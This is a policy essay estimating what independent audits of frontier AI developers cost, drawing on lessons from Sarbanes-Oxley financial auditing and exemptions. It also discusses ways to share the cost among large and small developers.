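Hardly anyone has published a careful estimate of what it costs to audit a frontier developer. A blogger cited in the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Apollo Research* estimated that it would cost a company $25 million to copy the work of two nonprofit evaluators. He guessed the nonprofits' budgets and added something for higher salaries. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that large companies pay 0.05 percent of their AI capital spending into a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each.

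| Source | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | A few hundred thousand to several million dollars a year | A very rough range for the auditor's fee alone |
| Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki | $25 million | A guess based on other guesses |
| Koivula and Tlaie | $10 million to $50 million per large company | A proposed contribution, similar in size to a big company's financial audit fees |

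The highest figure is more than a hundred times the lowest, partly because the sources measure different things. All three predate the embedded evaluators of autumn 2026, so none includes the cost of keeping a team inside a company for months. Judging by these figures, an audit costs little compared with a frontier model. The blogger compared his $25 million figure with a training cost of $25 billion to $75 billion, which makes it 0.1 percent at most. The share could be much larger for a developer whose model was cheap to train.

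### Two illustrations

In the first illustration, an assessment costs each developer $20 million. This price is hypothetical but falls within the range of the estimates above.

| Developer's yearly revenue | $20 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.04% |
| $500 million | 4% |
| $50 million | 40% |

The smallest company probably couldn't afford this cost, which would barely affect the largest. The middle row is the revenue threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. If Illinois's audit cost this much, a company just above the threshold would pay 4 percent of its revenue, while one just below would pay nothing.

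However, measuring the burden against revenue can exaggerate it. Birch, the rich start-up from the earlier comparison of American laws, has no revenue, but it spent $2 billion on AI last year. A $20 million assessment would equal 1 percent of that spending. A company that trained a capable model on a small budget would find the same bill much harder to pay.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months. Those who led the drafting of the European code expected its safety chapter to bind at most 15 companies. If 15 developers each had the same check once a year, the checks would take 360 person-months a year, the work of 30 full-time evaluators.

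The salaries would be affordable. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic paying around $400,000 a year. At that rate, Apollo's team would cost $800,000 for the four months, and all 15 checks would cost $12 million, excluding computing power and overheads. Finding the people would be harder. The Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that few outside organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and those organisations also have research and other contracts to staff.

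Other audits could take less or more work than Apollo's pilot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a check that lasts only six weeks, but Apollo is examining just one kind of risk, so a full audit would take more people. While evaluators are scarce, an equal duty makes large and small developers compete for them, and the large ones can pay more and offer more prestigious work.

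### What company audits did to small firms

Financial auditing offers better evidence, because American companies have had a similar duty for two decades. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the PCAOB, covers a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in its accounts, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. Under section 404(a), managers assess the controls themselves. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to assess them too, much as an outsider would check that an AI developer's controls work under the White House accord.

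In about 2006, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents, Fox News reported. These fees covered the whole audit, so section 404 accounts for only part of the gap.

GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) studied 98 companies that lost their exemption from section 404(b) between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost it. Fees rose by $80,000 the year before, as some companies paid auditors to help them prepare, and by $47,000 the year after. Because fees also rise as companies grow, GAO ran a separate comparison that controlled for revenue and found that companies subject to the duty paid 19 percent more. GAO warns that its sample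 can't represent all companies. The exact cost of section 404(b) is also unknown because auditors don't bill for it separately.

Companies also spend money on their own compliance work, which the auditor's fee doesn't cover. A biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 of internal costs. In a 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent about $1 million to $1.3 million a year internally on complying with the act, and companies above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. Costs therefore rise with size, but much more slowly than revenue. An AI audit would probably also cost small firms the largest share of their revenue, though the difference would be less extreme than in the $20 million example.

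Costs seem to have been highest at the start. One study that GAO reviewed found that fees rose more than 50 percent when companies first came under the duty between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8 percent a year for companies already covered. In 2007 the regulator dropped some procedures it considered unnecessary. AI auditing is at an even earlier stage, so its first prices may be a poor guide to later ones.

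### How the exemptions spread

Small companies complained, and the SEC kept postponing the duty for those with less than $75 million in publicly held shares. In 2010 Congress exempted them permanently. In 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years, and the revenue limit for that exemption is now $1.235 billion. In 2020 the SEC added another exemption for companies with under $100 million in revenue, even if their publicly held shares were worth several hundred million dollars. It had in mind businesses that, much like Birch, can spend years on research before selling anything, such as biotechnology firms.

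The evidence did not always support these changes. Claims Journal (2011) reported that SEC staff had studied companies with $75 million to $250 million in public shares and found no specific evidence that the savings would justify weaker investor protection. The SEC nevertheless exempted the low-revenue companies in this group nine years later.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to go much further. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* explains that the main threshold would be $2 billion in public shares, on the reasoning that larger companies attract more market attention and can better afford strict rules. The SEC estimated that another 26.7 percent of registered companies would become exempt from the auditor's check, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline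 and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. A duty that at first exempted only the smallest firms could end up covering a minority of firms. The FRONTIER Act's coverage could shrink in the same way, since the Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay small. A 2009 study by Gao, Wu and Zimmerman in the Journal of Accounting Research compared companies that could keep their exemption with similar ones that could not. The exempt companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders, and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also reported lower earnings and more bad news, which would tend to hold down the share price. This is only indirect evidence of motive, but it is consistent with managers trying to stay below the $75 million threshold.

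A RAND Corporation study, as described by Fox News, found that more small companies went private because of the act's costs. In testimony to a House committee, Cunningham (2025) argued that section 404(b) also discourages companies from listing, and supported bills to raise the thresholds. But GAO found that the effect of the 2012 exemptions on new listings was unclear.

An AI developer such as Birch could similarly avoid the FRONTIER Act's audit by delaying sales of its model and using it internally instead. That would defeat the audit's purpose, because the model would be no safer. A developer that kept its next training run below the computing threshold might at least produce a less capable model.

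### What the exempt firms missed

It is hard to tell how much protection the exemptions removed. From 2014 to 2016, about 2.5 percent of ordinary exempt companies had to correct a serious error in their accounts each year, roughly the same as the 2.7 percent of medium-sized companies under the full duty. But the rate for the newly listed companies exempted in 2012 was 4 percent. Young companies tend to have weaker controls, so this group needed an auditor to check them more than most, but it might have made more errors even with that check.

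Audits of companies' controls often missed problems. One study found that, among companies whose accounts later proved unreliable, auditors had criticised the controls in advance at only 34 percent. They had given the other 66 percent a favourable opinion, which they revised after the problem became public. An annual audit of AI developers is likely to miss dangerous ones quite often too.

Several studies that GAO reviewed found signs that being exempt also cost newly listed companies money, because investors knew less about them and wanted a lower price for their shares. An exempt company can still volunteer for the auditor's check, and since 2020 a box on its annual report has shown whether it had one. A similar public label might help customers identify AI developers that had volunteered for an audit.

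### A pledge that depended on rivals

A developer that accepts a duty alone also risks falling behind competitors. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

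Anthropic had a reason to drop its commitment to pause, since a company that pauses alone is likely to lose customers and perhaps researchers to its rivals. But competitors are likely to be closest when AI development is fastest, so the new policy no longer requires Anthropic to pause when a pause might matter most.

The case is weaker evidence about audits, because admitting an auditor burdens a company far less than stopping work. Seven months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did. It still slows down voluntarily at times, and in the autumn it postponed the next model's initial training by at least six weeks, Mynavi News reported. But it gave up its standing duty to stop regardless of what others were doing. Companies may be willing to accept checks even if their rivals don't, but unwilling to promise in advance to act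 on every result.

Anthropic's policy now depends partly on how far ahead of its competitors it is, and it can't judge that reliably if they keep their best models secret. A trusted evaluator at each company could report whether competitors had comparable models and safeguards without revealing how these worked.

### Whether audits protect the largest companies

Some critics think that large developers support audits because smaller rivals can't afford them. A company that already pays for outside tests loses little when a law requires them, while a newcomer has to find the money. Karpf makes a similar charge against Amodei. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei wants the government to impose testing practices Anthropic already has.

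Existing laws are somewhat reassuring because their main duties mostly don't apply to small companies. Large developers are also divided. Meta, for example, refused to sign the European code. Some supporters of outside checks, such as Hinton and Russell, have no frontier laboratory to protect.

The accusation fits Anthropic's own June proposal better, because that proposal would require an independent evaluator at Birch as well. But an assessment that cost 1 percent of Birch's spending would be a minor obstacle compared with the price of chips. The accusation is more convincing when it concerns companies that train good models cheaply, or how the system is run. If officials licensed only a few evaluators and the largest developers booked them all, a small company could have to wait months for permission to compete. Large companies could also write standards around their own methods, so that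 a cheaper method giving the same assurance would fail.

Karpf would rather rely on government enforcement, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do more to hold the industry liable for harm. Liability doesn't require every start-up to hire an auditor, and a company pays only if it causes damage. But payment comes after the harm, and a small developer that caused a disaster would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone. Liability and audits would probably work better together than alone.

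### Ways to share the cost

One remedy is for developers to share parts of an assessment. Evaluators could build one set of tests for biological or cyber risks and run it at every company, so that each paid only for running it. An evaluator could also compare rivals' models, which the rivals can't do themselves. To skip outside tests under the European code, Birch needs a comparison with Alder's flagship. An evaluator that knew both models could make that comparison and tell Birch only the result. The Commission would have to change the code to allow this, and Alder would have to trust the evaluator to keep its secrets.

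Firms could also divide the work. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a large accounting firm with an AI evaluation firm. Accountants could check whether staff followed the company's procedures, while the scarce AI specialists concentrated on the models. Contracts would be more complicated, and it might be less clear who was responsible for a mistake, but this seems a sensible way to make 30 person-years of expertise go further.

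Mutual recognition, in which one government accepts another's inspections instead of repeating them, would mainly help companies like Alder. The United States and the European Union do this for many medicine factories, and by 2019 American officials had judged the inspectorates of all the EU's member states capable enough. Governments might find it harder to agree on AI, because their laws require different checks. An Illinois auditor would check whether a developer followed its own framework, while European rules require tests of particular models. Regulators could start by accepting the same incident report or test results while still reaching their own conclusions. If they accepted each other's conclusions, a developer might look for the most lenient government and use its approval everywhere.

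A common fund could pay for the assessments. Koivula and Tlaie compare their proposal for one with the German inspection associations known as TÜV. These began after a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, when more than 20 businessmen founded a body to inspect and insure boilers. The AI fund would choose and pay the assessors, so they would risk less by criticising a company. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent exploration of alternatives to having the audited company pay.

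Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar each need one $20 million assessment over three years and share the cost in proportion to what they spent on AI.

| Developer | AI spending over three years | Cost if each pays for itself | Cost if they share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $40 billion | $20 million | About $52 million |
| Birch | $4 billion | $20 million | About $5 million |
| Cedar | $2.4 billion | $20 million | About $3 million |

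If the developers shared the cost in proportion to their AI spending, each would pay about 0.13 percent of that spending. A rate of 0.05 percent, which Koivula and Tlaie suggest for capital spending, would raise only about $23 million, enough for one of the three assessments. Sharing would make the financial burden equal relative to spending, but Alder would pay about $32 million towards checking its competitors. Alder's response would be a fair test of the accusation that large companies want audits in order to hurt small ones. Cedar, as a foreign company, might refuse to contribute.

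Taxpayers could also pay for some of the work, as they already do when government institutes test models. Cunningham notes that under section 404, companies pay for a safeguard that passive investors rely on. The mismatch between who pays and who benefits is greater for AI, because an audit that prevents a disaster helps many people who never bought anything from the developer. But a publicly funded inspectorate, like the IAEA, might lack the money for some of the inspections it promised.

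Neither kind of fund reduces the time a small company's staff spend with auditors, so duties still need to vary with risk. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a limited check of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far from dangerous capabilities, with more independent testing as it gets closer. Assessors can also repeat only the surprising or borderline results instead of every test, which saves time and computing power. Varying duties by risk seems better than exempting companies by size or age, which in financial auditing spared the newly listed firms that made the most serious errors.

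If every developer started with a short outside test and faced heavier checks only as dangers appeared, each step would add less cost, so companies would also have less reason to stop just below a threshold.
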